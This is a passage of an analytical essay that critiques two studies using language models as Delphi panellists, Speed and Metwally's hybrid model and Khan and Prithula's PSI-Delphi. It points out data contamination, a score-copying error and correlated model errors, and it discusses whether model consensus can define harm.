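Language models could make panels much cheaper. Saeri and colleagues used one only to summarise comments, but Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer a questionnaire alongside human experts.

A facilitator who knows the field first chooses the sources that Gemini may use and writes the questionnaire with Gemini's help. A small panel of senior experts then rates each statement from 1 to 5 and gives reasons, and Gemini does the same separately. The facilitator asks for clarification where needed, sorts the reasons into seven types (such as research evidence or practical experience), and decides whether the panel agrees.

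The type of consensus depends on the reasons as well as the ratings. "Strong" consensus requires at least 75% agreement and shared reasons. "Operational" consensus covers 67% to 74%, with only minor reservations. "Conditional" consensus applies when the ratings differ but the reasons point to the same conditions. If one panellist rates "losing a job to AI is a harm" at 5 and another at 2, but both write that it depends on whether the worker finds a comparable job, the facilitator could record agreement on a statement that includes that condition. This is useful for definitions because a percentage rule would show only a split.

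Speed and Metwally compared Gemini with experts in several ways.

| Comparison | Material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Published expert consensus | 40 conclusions from six sources on health | Full match on 38, partial match on 2 |
| Six sleep specialists | 20 statements about insomnia | Same direction on 19 |
| Six strength-training experts | 159 items | Gemini diverged on 4 |

The first result is the least convincing. Speed and Metwally limited Gemini to sources from before each consensus, but the six consensus documents appeared between 2012 and 2024, and the model came out in 2025. Its training data may have included their conclusions, and restricting its sources afterwards wouldn't remove what it had already learned. The paper's discussion also reports 84% agreement on 32 items, which conflicts with the 38 out of 40 reported elsewhere.

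The insomnia comparison used new human answers, but its questions came from one of those six sources, so Gemini could have had access to the published conclusions here too. Matching the direction of a majority can also be easy. If the specialists agreed with 18 of the 20 statements, a program that always answered "agree" would score 90%. In the one mismatch, Gemini endorsed a newer class of sleeping drug without reservation, while the specialists gave mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data. The specialists also often gave reasons based on experience or practical constraints, which Gemini never did.

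Speed and Metwally then used the full method with two six-person panels on fitness training. They report consensus on 132 of 143 items about endurance running. On strength training, they counted 60 items as strong consensus, 94 as conditional and 5 as operational. These add up to all 159 items, although they also mention some that failed. Without the conditional category, only 65 items (41%) would have reached consensus. The result therefore depends heavily on one facilitator's view of which differences could be reconciled. The same person also judged how well Gemini matched the experts. Google funded the study and employed both researchers, which is another reason for an independent facilitator to repeat it.

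Both fitness panels answered only once, so nobody reconsidered a rating after seeing the group's answers. The study was closer to a structured survey than to a usual Delphi study.

Speed and Metwally also gave the strength questionnaire to eight less experienced practitioners. About 65% of their ratings were in the same direction as the senior panel's, but only 38% of their reasons followed similar logic. The researchers concluded that including these practitioners risked distorting the results. Excluding people on this basis may be right for exercise programmes, where experience teaches people what works, but it would be a bad rule for defining harm. It treats the senior experts' reasoning as the standard, so a patient who disagreed with them about which losses matter would score badly.

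### PSI-Delphi: a panel with no people on it

In *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, a technical report from December 2025, Khan and Prithula replaced all the panellists with language models. Their example question is how strongly regulators should protect different things from harm when schools use generative AI, which is close to the problem of defining harm.

1. The researchers write one prompt that defines the task, the terms and the scoring range.
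2. Each model restates the task and the key terms in its own words, without scoring anything. The researchers exclude any model that misunderstands them.
3. Each model separately scores every item and gives a reason.
4. A human mediator checks the answers for incoherence and made-up claims, but doesn't edit their substance.
5. Each model receives the others' anonymous scores and reasons, along with the averages, and may revise its scores.
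6. The researchers repeat this until the scores are close enough, and then take the average.

Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 scored six items from 5 to 10 in two rounds. Their agreement on the order of the items, measured by Kendall's W, rose from 0.984 to 0.996 between rounds. Their agreement on the scores themselves, measured by the intraclass correlation, rose from 0.923 to 0.962. These two measures were used to decide when to stop.

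The first-round figures appear to be wrong. One model's second-round notes include its first-round scores, and most of them differ from those in the published chart.

| Item | First model | Second model, per chart | Second model, per its notes | Third model | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Quality of knowledge | 9.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Society | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.67 |
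| Data | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Educational processes | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Institutions | 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 |

The second model's written reasons suggest a copying error. The reason in the row for quality of knowledge is about public trust and equity, and the reason in the row for society is about truthfulness. The model probably listed the items in its own order, and someone then copied its answers into the chart without matching them to the rows. Using the scores from the model's notes lowers the first-round W from 0.984 to 0.87, below the 0.90 that Khan and Prithula treat as very strong agreement.

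The mistake also seems to have reached the panel. The third model's notes give a first-round average of 7.67 for data, which is correct only if the second model's score was 7 rather than 6. So at least one model revised its answers after receiving false feedback, as human panellists did in experiments in the 1970s. The mediator had checked the answers for coherence but evidently missed the error.

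The second model then changed all five of its scores that were below 10. It ended with the same scores as the first model on every item except society, while the first model changed nothing. Khan and Prithula call it striking that the panel ranked the quality of knowledge above society, but the second model had ranked society higher until it saw the others' answers. The convergence could reflect good arguments, or a tendency to go along with whatever the prompt presents as the group's view. Rerunning the panel with deliberately altered averages would help separate these explanations, and would cost very little with language models.

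### Are three models three opinions?

Agreement among language models from different companies may add little to one model's answer, because the models learn from much of the same public text. It may be closer to one doctor's opinion repeated three times than to a shared diagnosis from three doctors who trained in different countries.

For questions with a correct answer, a standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* panellists are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

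effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As an invented example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 for language models and 0.2 for a varied panel of people. Three models then count as about 1.2 independent opinions, and a hundred still count as only about 1.2, because they make the same mistakes. Twenty people count as about 4.2.

To measure how correlated the models' errors are, a researcher would have to give models and people the same questions with known answers and check whether the models tend to be wrong on the same questions. The models' agreement alone isn't enough, since they might agree because they are all right. Speed and Metwally's comparisons can't show this either, because they measured whether one model matched the experts. A model trained on the experts' publications could match them almost perfectly without adding any independent evidence.

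Value judgments have no correct answer to average towards, so the formula doesn't apply. If models agree that people matter more than institutions, that shows at most that this view is common in their training text or that their developers encouraged it. The authority objection is also stronger against models than against human experts, because a language model can't speak for the people who would live with the definition. Khan and Prithula concede that the models lack lived experience and have less legitimacy in regulation. They recommend using PSI-Delphi for early exploration, with human experts checking the results.

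Language models seem most useful as assistants on the less contested parts of a definition. They can suggest harms that a panel might have overlooked, propose ways to sort them, and find overlapping categories. They can also test a severity scale by applying it to hundreds of incidents, if people check a sample. They shouldn't decide how many injuries are as bad as a billion dollars of damage.

The most valuable step in PSI-Delphi may be having each model restate the question before any scoring. This resembles asking a few people to explain a question in their own words before a human panel sees it, except that a facilitator should use their misunderstandings to improve the wording rather than to exclude those people.
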